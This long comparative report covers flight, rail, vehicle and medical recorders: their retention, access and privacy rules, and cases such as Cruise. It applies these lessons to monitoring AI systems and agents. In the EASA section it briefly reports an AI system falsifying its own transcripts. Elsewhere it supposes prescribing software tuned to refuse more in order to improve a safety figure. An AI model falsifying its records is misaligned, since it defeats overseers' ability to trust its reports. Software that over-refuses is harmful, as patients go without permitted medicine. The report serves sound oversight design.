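Longer storage helps, but people also have to know when to stop the overwriting. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers share this responsibility with the crew, who previously held it alone. The NTSB wants the FAA to require similar procedures at all operators with voice recorders. It made a similar request in 2002, and the FAA responded in 2003 with a notice advising operators to add the step to their checklists. In Europe, a 2013 EASA proposal listed frequent overwriting among four recorder problems to fix.

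### The move to 25 hours

The EU requires 25-hour voice recorders on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021. The requirement follows a standard for large commercial aircraft adopted in 2016 by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency.

The United States caught up in stages. A 2024 law required 25 hours on airliners built from 16 May 2025, and the FAA issued its own rule on 2 February 2026. The current dates appear in the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026:

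- Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must already comply.
- Aircraft of at least 27,000 kg with 29 or fewer passenger seats must comply if they are built on or after 2 February 2027.
- Lighter aircraft must comply if they are built on or after 2 February 2029, provided that they already have to carry a voice recorder.
- Airlines must refit existing airliners by 16 May 2030.

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one on a new aircraft, and that its rule will cost $6.6 million a year. Refitting every aircraft that now carries a voice recorder would cost roughly $582 million for equipment alone. This was one reason the FAA left refits out of its rule, though Congress had already ordered them for airliners.

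The cost estimate is fairly precise, but the benefit is much harder to put in dollars. L3Harris, which makes voice recorders, estimated that refits would bring financial benefits of $31 million a year. The FAA declined to use a figure like this because it couldn't predict future incidents or show that any safety improvement would result solely from the audio. Relying on judgement about the benefit seems reasonable when the longer recording adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a recorder, but it wouldn't justify recording everything indefinitely.

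### Who may use the recordings

ICAO's Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation, bars the investigating state from releasing cockpit voice or image recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes this central protection in its position on flight recorders.

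The European Union has written this into Regulation 996/2010, with detailed rules on access. After an accident, the lead safety investigator gets immediate control of the recorders, even if prosecutors have opened their own inquiry. The judicial authority can send an official to accompany the recorders to the laboratory. EASA and the national regulators that license pilots can take part in the investigation as advisers, but they can't attend the read-out of a voice or image recorder.

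Permitted uses depend on the type of record. Cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts are for safety investigation only. Maintenance and airworthiness staff may also use data from the flight data recorder, and others may use it for other purposes if the operator removes identifying details or discloses the data under secure procedures. These other purposes include routine monitoring, in which an airline can study thousands of approaches without naming the pilots.

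The final report must protect the anonymity of the people involved and state that the investigation's only aim is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue blame in a separate process, and can sometimes obtain the protected recordings. A court or other competent authority may order disclosure of strictly necessary data if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to safety investigations. In practice, pilots' protection depends heavily on how judges weigh the two.

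United States law restricts what particular agencies can do with cockpit voice recordings. The FAA may not use information from a recorder to impose a civil penalty or act against a pilot's certificate. Federal non-disclosure law binds NTSB staff who learn what is on a recording, and they can be disciplined for premature or unauthorised release, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019). But when the FAA returns a recorder to the airline, the FAA has no authority over what the airline does with the audio.

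British rules, which the UK kept from EU law, do apply to the airline. Under the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings*, an operator must preserve recorder data for 60 days after an accident or serious incident, or until the investigators direct otherwise. It can use the audio for its own safety work only if every crew member concerned has consented in advance. A technician who checks that the recorder works must also protect the crew's privacy. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(1a) Handling of flight recorder recordings* suggests, for example, listening through headphones.

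### The bargain with crews

These restrictions amount to a bargain in which crews accept constant recording and the people who might punish them get little or no access to the recordings. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(1) Handling of flight recorder recordings* advises putting part of this bargain in writing, with the airline and representatives chosen by the union or the crew signing the procedure for using audio.

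Cockpit recordings are most useful to investigators when pilots speak freely. Speaking freely also protects passengers, since a first officer who hesitates to question the captain may let an error pass. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents some US pilots, told the FAA that longer recordings could make crews less willing to talk openly. This was a prediction, and the FAA's summary of the comments mentions no measurements of the effect.

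Privacy came up in 37 of the 114 submissions on the 25-hour rule. Several unions feared that recordings would leak. The Independent Pilots Association said that some countries use voice recordings to criminalise accidents, contrary to Annex 13. Three individuals pointed out that 25 hours would reach back into earlier, unrelated flights. This last objection seems particularly strong because it follows from the longer recording itself. Investigators could hear the conversation of a morning crew that did nothing wrong because another crew had an incident on the same aircraft that evening.

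The FAA replied that the existing protections apply to a recording of any length, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing or leaking one. It concluded that the investigative need outweighed the privacy concern. This reply is a fair defence of the FAA's own conduct, but many objections were about employers, courts and foreign prosecutors. The FAA simply advised people with concerns about airlines to raise them with the airlines.

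US rules protect safety information that airlines provide voluntarily. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), an advisory committee on recorders noted that this protection might not cover operators required to monitor their flights, and recommended extending it to information from mandatory programmes. In any sector, regulators who make logging compulsory without updating existing protections could remove people's incentive to cooperate.

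### The dispute over cockpit video

Accident investigators have wanted cockpit cameras for decades because sound and flight data can't always show what was on a screen or which switch a pilot reached for. Airlines have had little success introducing them, which the reference article *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* attributes to resistance from pilots' organisations. Railways have had a similar argument about cameras in the driver's cab.

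The FAA's committee, which included investigators, airlines, manufacturers and unions, opposed mandatory cockpit image recorders for airlines and for charter and commuter operators. Its chairs accepted that the images could provide considerable information, but said that people outside the United States continue to sensationalise and misuse flight recordings, and that US rules don't protect a crew that lands in another country.

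It also drew on a British study of image recorders. People can perform complex tasks less well when they know they are being monitored, and pilots may find it intrusive to have their faces and expressions recorded. According to the study, images are also easy to misinterpret, and so compelling that an investigator may not notice the mistake. Cameras facing back towards the crew had drawbacks and didn't help investigators observe crew behaviour. These findings weaken the case for filming faces much more than the case for filming the instruments.

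The same committee wanted the FAA to require image and audio recorders on all charter helicopters, although it opposed them for charter operators generally. This is probably because many smaller helicopters have neither a flight data recorder nor a voice recorder, so a camera might provide the only record of an accident. On an airliner, it would supplement two good records. A camera that films the same things can therefore be proportionate or excessive, depending on the aircraft's other recorders.

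### What EASA would have an AI system record

EASA has applied this experience to AI in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers machine-learning systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It identifies at least three uses for recorded data, each with a different reader:

- The airline or other user checks that day-to-day operations with the system are safe, for example through flight data monitoring.
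- The company that applied for the system's approval looks for departures from expected behaviour. It might find that the system now receives different inputs from those its designers assumed.
- Safety investigators reconstruct what happened before an accident or incident, under Annex 13 and Regulation 996/2010.

Only investigators need a crash-protected recorder. EASA allows a single recording system to serve more than one purpose, and says it is often better to send the data to a dedicated recorder than to have the AI system store them. A dedicated recorder should also make the record harder for the AI system to falsify, which was a problem with the transcripts at OpenAI.

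One of EASA's use cases is a system that guides a landing visually. Suppose such a system finds the runway with a camera, and its designers have shown that it works in daylight with at least 5 km of visibility. These conditions are part of its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. One evening, a crew uses it in thick haze, and it places the runway 40 metres to the right of its true position.

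EASA's objectives, which it numbers EXP-05 to EXP-09, would apply as follows:

1. **EXP-05:** The system checks whether its inputs are within the design domain. Here, it should detect that the images are too hazy.
2. **EXP-06:** It checks whether its outputs are within specified performance limits. A runway that appears to jump 40 metres between images should fail this check.
3. **EXP-07:** It checks whether its confidence in the output is high enough. Haze should lower the confidence, though a badly calibrated system could be confidently wrong.
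4. **EXP-08:** The results of all three checks go into the recorded data.
5. **EXP-09:** The applicant provides the means to record and retrieve whatever data people need to explain, after the flight, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

Under EASA's objectives, recording should start automatically, no later than the AI system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. It should stop automatically when the system stops or at some point afterwards. Nobody has to remember to turn the recorder on, and if it stops promptly, idle time on the ground won't overwrite the flight data. But the objectives set no minimum recording duration, so a recorder with little memory could still overwrite the data from an incident that nobody reports until the following week.

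For routine monitoring, the data should show what each deviation was, when it occurred and, where applicable, how severe it was. The airline or manufacturer should also be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. In the example, the airline might discover that crews regularly use the system in haze, and the manufacturer might discover that the system's confidence measure fails in those conditions. Both need timely and complete access to the data, and tools that convert it into a form people can understand.

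Accident investigators need an accurate sequence of all the system's inputs and outputs. A system on board an aircraft needs a crashworthy memory that holds data for long periods without power and can be found in the wreckage. Investigators also need to be able to tell when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA says this may require recording the user's conversations with other people, or their actions at the workstation, for instance with images.

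This provision could indirectly introduce cameras into the cockpit. There is a sound reason for it. If the landing system gave a correct warning and the pilot missed it during a radio call, the system's data alone would show an investigator the warning but not why it had no effect. But a recording justified by the need to explain a machine would be a recording of a person. EASA says to add such recordings only "as necessary", which gives wide discretion to whoever decides what is necessary.

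Existing law protects cockpit voice and image recordings from most uses other than accident investigation. It is less clear how the law would treat a spoken instruction to an AI system that the manufacturer logs for performance monitoring, even though the protected voice recording could contain the same words. If the airline, the manufacturer and investigators all use one file, protection has to depend on the content and purpose of each record, because all the records come from the same device.

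EASA's objectives would be harder to apply to an agent than to a landing system. Engineers can specify a range of visibility for a landing system, but it is difficult to define normal limits for an agent that reads any document or web page it finds. The phrase "inputs and outputs" is also ambiguous for an agent. Investigators would need it to cover every tool call and handover, as well as the user's request and the final action.

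### From guidance towards rules

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA says in its AI roadmap that it has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design.

Two newer documents would take this further. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging. The proposal is meant first to support AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and EASA hopes to extend the framework to other domains later. EASA was still presenting it as a proposal in September 2026, so airlines and manufacturers don't yet have binding aviation rules on what an AI system must record.

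EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. Consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA still listed the issue as "proposed" in September. EASA (2026) describes it as building on Issue 02 and as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent. EASA mentions no change to the recording objectives in its announcement.

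Those objectives would apply differently at Level 3. EXP-09 covers the system's interactions with its user, but an aircraft with nobody supervising it may have none to record. There would also be less reason for a cockpit camera, and no crew whose privacy needed protection. But if a remote supervisor watched several aircraft at once, that person's privacy would need protection instead, since a recording could cover their entire shift.

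## Rail and road: recording the machine and recording the driver

Railways have gone further than airlines in filming the people in control. Canada has required voice and video recorders in the cabs of most main-line locomotives since September 2022, and the United States will require cameras in passenger locomotives from October 2027. Both countries' trains also carry event recorders, which store operating data such as speed and braking. These are much less controversial than cameras, and US rail unions cite them as a reason not to record anything more.

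### The locomotive event recorder

A US regulation, 49 CFR 229.135, requires an event recorder on trains that run faster than 30 mph. The recorder must store speed, direction of travel, time, distance, throttle position and the use of the brakes, according to *Locomotive event recorders* in the trade magazine Trains. Congress's statutory definition, in govinfo's *Event recorders*, also calls for the device to resist tampering. The Federal Railroad Administration's first event recorder rules took effect in May 1995. The devices are fairly cheap. One regional railroad paid $12,000 per locomotive to equip its first two.

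A railroad must preserve the data for a year after any accident it has to report. Investigators can use the data to work out how fast the train was going and when the driver braked, but not why the driver braked late. The driver might have been asleep, looking at a phone or dealing with an alarm, and the speed and brake readings could be identical in all three cases.

The derailment of an Amtrak train at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 shows the difference between recording the machine and recording the driver. The train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit. Using audio and image recorders in the locomotive cab, the NTSB established that neither a personal phone nor the brief conversations between the engineer and the conductor had caused the accident. Without that finding, the railroad might have responded with a stricter phone policy that addressed the wrong problem.

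A recorder has to save its data quickly to be useful in a crash. When an Amtrak passenger train hit a stationary freight train at Cayce, South Carolina, in February 2018, the outward-facing recorder lost roughly the last minute of images and a few minutes of audio, so the recording did not show the misaligned switch that led to the accident. The NTSB asked for a rule on how often recorders must move data from temporary to permanent memory.

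### What a cab camera adds, and what the US left out

The Federal Railroad Administration's rule on cameras, *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023), implemented an act of Congress. The agency described a case that no event recorder could have revealed. An engineer covered the cameras in his cab, apparently unaware of another on the ceiling, which filmed him as he appeared to play a game on an electronic device while driving a moving freight train.

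The agency expected most of the safety benefit to come from deterrence, since crews who know that a supervisor might review random footage should be less likely to use their phones. The agency searched the literature but found no suitable figure for how well cameras work, so it described the benefits in words. It estimated the costs at $42 million to $87 million over ten years, discounted at 7% a year.

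The rule leaves out audio. The engineer of a passenger train is usually alone in the cab, and radio calls are often already recorded, so the agency doubted that microphones would capture much useful information. It also worried about recording private conversations when crews gather in the cab of a stopped train. Audio recorders would have cost another $25 million to $98 million over the first four years.

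The rule also leaves out freight trains. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticised the omission of both freight trains and audio recording on the day the rule came out, in the NTSB's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023). The argument that audio is less useful because engineers work alone applies to passenger trains, whose cabs the FRA contrasts with freight cabs. Covering freight would therefore have weakened the case against audio.

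The agency excluded freight mainly because of cost and because the largest freight railroads were already installing cameras. Their trade association expected them to have about 20,500 inward-facing cameras "in the near future". The agency estimated that only 1% of the smaller freight railroads had installed any.

The unions opposed compulsory cameras on freight trains, but wanted any railroad that installed them voluntarily to follow the rule's protections for employees. The agency refused, but said it expected freight railroads to behave consistently with the rule, and that it could reject a railroad's testing programme if the railroad used cameras to retaliate against staff. There are only about 4,200 passenger locomotives, so most cab cameras in the country are probably outside the rule.

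### The US and Canadian rules compared

The current US text is in the eCFR's *Locomotive image and audio recording devices*, and the Canadian text is in the Government of Canada's *Locomotive Voice and Video Recorder Regulations* (2020).

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Lead locomotives of intercity and commuter passenger trains | Controlling locomotives of large railways, local passenger services and many mid-sized railways, including freight |
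| Content | Images of the cab and the track ahead; audio optional | Voice and video inside the cab |
| Recording time | Whenever the train moves; longer if the railroad chooses | From engine on to engine off |
| Retention | At least the latest 12 hours; one year after a reportable accident | The latest 48 hours, then automatic erasure unless a permitted purpose applies |
| Routine use | Tests of employees chosen at random, within 72 hours of their shift | One random selection a month, in clips of 30 minutes |
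| Discipline | Any breach of federal safety rules or the railroad's operating rules | Seven listed threats to safety |
| Access | Authorised staff, under a chain-of-custody procedure | Designated people, with a monthly access report to crews |

Canada records more than the United States but lets companies look at much less of it. Canadian cameras must record at 15 frames per second and show the crew's faces clearly enough to make out their expressions. US cameras must record at least five frames per second, with enough detail to show what crew members do. The US regulator had proposed that the images also show whether someone was physically incapacitated, but dropped this as too subjective. That seems wise, given the British finding that aviation accident investigators could easily misread images of pilots.

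The difference in retention between the US and Canada is hard to explain. The US regulator rejected 24 hours of recording as impractical after Amtrak called the cost "astronomical" and said that nothing on the market could store more than about 14 hours. But Canada's 48-hour requirement had been in force for over a year when the US rule came out. The US regulator compared its standards with Canada's and reported no concerns. Cost may still be a good reason for a shorter period, but by 2023 the argument that recorders couldn't store enough looked weak.

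Canada regulates routine viewing in detail. In the week before each month begins, a company uses a random number generator to pick one day. It then picks at least two of the locomotives due to run that day, but no more than 10% of them, and up to three start times for each. It downloads exactly 30 minutes from each start time. A railway with 100 locomotives running on the chosen day could therefore review at most 15 hours of recordings that month. It can't draw again if the first selection shows nothing of interest, and it must erase the clips within 30 days unless they reveal one of the listed threats. Nobody who schedules or manages employees may make the selection, and nobody who directly manages train crews may view the clips.

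The US rule also requires random selection when a railroad uses recordings to test whether employees follow the rules. The 72-hour limit stops a supervisor from searching old footage of one person. But a railroad may also use recordings to investigate a breach of its operating rules, and the text doesn't require random selection for that, so a supervisor who suspects someone can presumably go straight to the footage.

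In Canada, a company that comes across misconduct in a recording can act on it only if it is on a set list, which includes using a mobile phone, lying down to sleep, drinking, reading material unrelated to the job, and failing to call out information that the rules require crew members to share. The company must notify everyone identifiable in the recording, tell the employee it considers responsible within 30 days whether it will use the footage, and let that employee see the footage on request. It then keeps the recording for at least two years, which preserves evidence for both the employee and the company.

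After an accident, a Canadian railway company may view recordings only if it already knows which locomotive was involved and has reason to believe that something in the cab contributed. It can't search the recordings to identify the train. Government inspectors and the transport minister can demand recordings on their own authority, and the minister can ask for random samples.

Canada also requires a record of who looks at the recordings. Each time someone opens or downloads one, the system must automatically create an unalterable entry with that person's electronic signature, the time, the locomotive and the period of the footage. Train crews receive these entries every month. The US rule requires security against unauthorised access but doesn't require that crews be told who viewed the recordings. A similar access record would be easy to add to an AI agent's log, and it would let a doctor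 or patient find out who had read about them.

### The unions' objections

The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a US union, wanted cameras to stop recording when the train stops. It said this is the only time crews can eat, rest or use the toilet, and that a camera might film someone changing clothes or expressing breast milk. Two other labour organisations suggested a five-minute delay before the cameras switched off, so that they would still record the immediate aftermath of an accident. The NTSB wanted recording whenever the locomotive has power, because crews also do safety work on stationary trains, such as briefings before a job and calls to the emergency services after an accident.

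The Federal Railroad Administration left the decision to railroads but banned filming in the toilet compartment. It reasoned that supervisors and inspectors can enter the cab unannounced, and that courts have accepted reduced privacy for railway workers. This reasoning is incomplete, because an inspector who visits the cab for ten minutes sees much less than a camera records over a whole shift. The five-minute delay would have addressed much of the unions' complaint, but many of the briefings would have gone unrecorded.

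The Brotherhood also predicted that drivers would perform for the camera instead of reacting to events on the track, and that constant filming would make them more stressed and tired. The agency replied that passenger railroads had used cameras for years without any observable effect on safety. But it had also found no usable estimate of how much cameras improve safety. The agency went ahead despite this uncertainty about the benefits, so weak evidence is a poor reason for it to dismiss the possible harm.

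The Brotherhood also worried that cameras could weaken the agency's confidential reporting scheme, which lets railroad employees report near misses without fear of punishment. It argued that managers who can watch accumulated footage may lose interest in those reports and simply discipline the people they see. The agency said it knew of no evidence that existing cameras had damaged the scheme, and the union had offered none. The effect on reporting would still be worth checking, because a confidential report can explain why a mistake happened, which footage alone does not show.

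The sharpest disagreement was over discipline. Congress banned railroads from using cab recordings to retaliate against employees. SMART, a transport workers' union, thought the ban should cover punishment for rule violations that a camera happens to reveal. The agency interpreted retaliation as other employment law does, to mean acts such as punishing a whistleblower. Under this interpretation, a railroad can discipline a driver it catches texting, but can't keep watching a union representative in order to catch him in a mistake. Canada's closed list makes this distinction less important because companies there can't use the footage to punish minor lapses.

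### What happened when truckers' hours were monitored

Trucking offers better evidence on how people respond to monitoring. US rules limit most drivers of goods trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Strict enforcement began in April 2018.

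Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the mandate's effects in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), using federal records of roadside inspections and crashes from before and after it began. Most of the largest carriers already had electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers could therefore compare them with small carriers and independent drivers, many of whom were switching from paper. Anything else that affected the whole industry, such as bad weather or a rise in freight demand, should have shown up in both groups.

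Compliance with the hours rules improved substantially, especially among small carriers. But the researchers found no evidence that crashes fell, and small carriers received more citations for unsafe driving, including speeding. The device recorded how long drivers drove but didn't limit their speed. Drivers are often paid by the mile, so they probably drove faster to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

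Small carriers differ from large ones in ways that could have affected the trend, and serious crashes are rare enough that the study might have missed a modest improvement. Still, unsafe driving rose after the mandate even though hours violations fell, which is a good reason not to treat better compliance as proof of better safety.

The finding doesn't transfer directly to software, because an AI agent has no wages to protect, doesn't get tired, and won't be reliably deterred by logging. This also weakens the analogy with cab cameras, which were expected to help mostly through deterrence. Monitoring an agent has to help mainly by letting people find and fix faults.

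The companies that build and run agents respond to incentives. If Utah judged Doctronic only on how many unsafe prescription renewals its software approved, the company could improve that figure by making the software refuse more often, and some patients would run out of blood pressure medicine. The state would also need to count wrongful refusals.

### Recording whether the driver or the system was in control

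Recorders in cars that partly drive themselves need to show whether the person or the system was driving, which older vehicle recorders didn't need to do. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires each car with such a system to have a "data storage system for automated driving".

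This device records a short list of events, including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a serious failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver taking the wheel. If several events happen within the same second, the record must show their order. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

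Suppose a car hits a stationary lorry, and the driver blames the automated driving system. The record might show that the system issued a takeover request at 14:03:10, that he took the wheel at 14:03:16, and that the car detected a collision at 14:03:19. He was in control at impact, but had been for only three seconds. Investigators would need speed and sensor data to judge whether that was long enough. Without the record, they might have only the driver's and the manufacturer's accounts of who was in control.

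The device collects very little about the driver and can show who was in control without a camera or microphone. AI agents could use an equivalent. For a prescription, it would record whether the software or a doctor made the final decision, when control passed between them, and why. The record wouldn't explain the decision, but it could settle a dispute over who made it without anyone reading the patient's conversation.

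Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping and related manoeuvres on suitable roads. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems by June 2026.

The United States relies more on reports that companies write themselves. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it switched itself off just before the impact. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

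### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

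The first collision was the human driver's fault, and the car might not have been able to avoid the second. But an outside engineering firm later found that the dragging happened because the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Regulators most needed to know about this part of the incident, since every other Cruise car could have made the same mistake.

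Cruise had the video, and many of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. When staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day, they didn't mention it. The department later said the footage it saw had ended with the car's first stop and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing the footage clearly.

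Whichever account of the meeting is right, Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the standing order described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine as part of a deal to defer prosecution. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

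The recorder worked, and a tamper-evident log would not have helped, because nobody needed to alter the video to mislead the regulators. The regulators depended on Cruise to tell them which part mattered. An airline in the same position would have had to hand its recorders to investigators, who would have read them out in their own laboratory. A comparable rule for driverless cars or AI agents would require the company to send the regulator its written report and the complete recording of any serious incident, from well before the first error until the system had stopped acting. The regulator would also need staff with enough time and expertise to watch all of it.

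## Medicine: access logs, device reports and agents that handle patient data

Medicine has several separate records rather than a single recorder like the ones investigators recover from aircraft and locomotives. Hospitals log who opens each patient's file, manufacturers and hospitals report device failures to regulators, and a small number of operating theatres film surgery. Different people read each record, and each leaves out problems that an AI agent could cause.

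### Logs of who opened a patient's file

45 CFR 164.312(b), a rule under the US health privacy law HIPAA, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, but an entry typically gives the user, the patient, the time, the part of the record accessed, and whether the user viewed or changed it. A related rule requires these organizations to review their logs regularly.

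Access logs are good at exposing staff who open the records of patients they aren't treating. At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, 23 security guards used their logins to read the records of 419 people, and the hospital paid $240,000 in 2023 to settle the case with federal regulators. Security guards rarely have a reason to open a medical file, so such entries stand out in a log.

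Logs reveal improper access only if somebody reviews them. At Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice stayed active. Somebody used it every day from April 2011 to April 2012 and accessed the records of 80,000 people. The group wasn't regularly reviewing its logs, although it had identified this risk in several assessments. It paid $5.5 million over the breach in 2017.

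An access log doesn't show whether the treatment was right or why someone opened a file, so a nurse covering for a colleague can look much the same as one who is curious about a neighbour. If staff share a password, the log can also identify the wrong person. The same would happen if an agent used a doctor's login, because the log would show that the doctor had opened the file. HIPAA's rules require a unique identifier for each user, so a hospital should presumably give an agent its own and record the person it was working for.

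The hospital's privacy staff and federal regulators can use the log, and lawyers sometimes obtain it in malpractice cases. Patients have weaker rights. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures, but it leaves out those made for treatment, payment or the hospital's own operations. In 2011, the US health department proposed letting patients see everyone who had opened their electronic record, but never adopted the idea. Canadian train crews, by contrast, get a monthly list of everyone who viewed their footage.

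Access logs also hold detailed information about staff. In *Tethered to the EHR*, Brian Arndt and colleagues (2017) used them to study the working days of 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and found that the doctors spent almost six hours a day in the records system. Doctors can cite this as evidence when they complain about paperwork, but a manager could use the same method to rank individual doctors.

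### Reports of device failures

US manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days but don't have to report malfunctions. The FDA removes patients' identities from the reports and publishes them in a public database called MAUDE.

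This works reasonably well for an infusion pump that stops pumping, because a nurse can see the fault. Wrong advice from software is harder to notice. Suppose a program is specified to find 90% of strokes on brain scans, and it does. If it misses a stroke, it may still be meeting its specification, so the manufacturer might not consider the miss a malfunction. The doctor who relied on the program may never find out that it was wrong.

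For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell. A report that names the device and the injury but omits the software's input and output is of little use for finding the fault.

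In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues (2025) found another gap. They linked 823 AI devices to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all about a handful of products. Most of the other devices may be very safe, or people may not be connecting the devices' errors with patients' injuries. MAUDE can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't record how often people used each device. Neither study measured how many events went unreported, which would require an independent count of injuries.

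An agent's mistake could easily go unnoticed in the same way. In the hypothetical lisinopril case, an emergency doctor treating a man who had fainted on twice his proper dose would probably attribute it to an ordinary prescribing error. Doctronic has agreed to tell pharmacists when a renewal came from an AI system, but the agreement doesn't require it to tell doctors who treat the patient later.

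About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. These findings are only mildly reassuring because doctors were still authorising every renewal, so the software had little chance to harm anyone by itself. The contract also requires Doctronic to report an adverse outcome only when it "becomes aware" of one, and the company may not learn of adverse outcomes if it doesn't follow up with patients.

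### What the FDA expects after a device goes on sale

The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should monitor generative AI devices in use. In draft guidance from January 2025, it said makers of AI devices should generally have a plan to "identify and respond to changes in performance", as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. In its *Request For Public Comment* later that year, the agency sought ideas for measuring performance in real use. It asked about health records, device logs and patient feedback as sources of evidence, according to Katten's *FDA seeks stakeholder feedback on AI enabled medical device performance* (2025).

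Industry groups urged the FDA to rely on existing controls, such as complaint handling and quality management, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This would spare manufacturers a second set of procedures. But a complaint system depends on someone noticing the mistake, and the existing reports on AI have the same weakness.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. It proposes to judge risk by how autonomous a device is and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper's examples of full autonomy include prescribing medication, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Before approval, a device would go through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more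 uncertainty at that stage and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

That trade could get useful products to patients sooner, and some faults appear only in ordinary use. But it makes sense only if the monitoring is much better than the current reporting system. If readers can't tell from a third of reports whether AI contributed, more such reports would be a poor substitute for testing.

Monitoring also has to keep up with changes to the product. US law lets a manufacturer make certain planned changes without a new application if the FDA has accepted the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Many generative AI products depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which could change the model on its own schedule. Manufacturers may therefore have to monitor that model as well as their own software, according to National Law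 Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

None of this is binding yet. The discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, as RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

Utah has meanwhile authorised trials of autonomous prescribing. In January, the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July, it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the FDA doesn't treat Doctronic's software as a medical device, its reporting rules for devices don't apply either. A regulator might then learn of harm to a patient only through Doctronic's contract with the state or a complaint from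 the patient.

### Cameras in the operating theatre

Surgery has come closest to copying the flight recorder. The best-known system, the Operating Room Black Box, was developed at a Toronto hospital. It combines video of the room and from the camera inside the patient with audio and readings such as heart rate.

*First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (James Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports on recordings of 132 consecutive patients having planned keyhole surgery at one hospital. Trained reviewers found a median of 20 errors and eight resulting events, such as bleeding, per operation. They also counted a median of 138 distracting sounds, including alarms and doors. Their definition of an error included small slips of technique, so an error did not necessarily injure the patient. Still, a surgeon's written note would rarely mention most of these errors.

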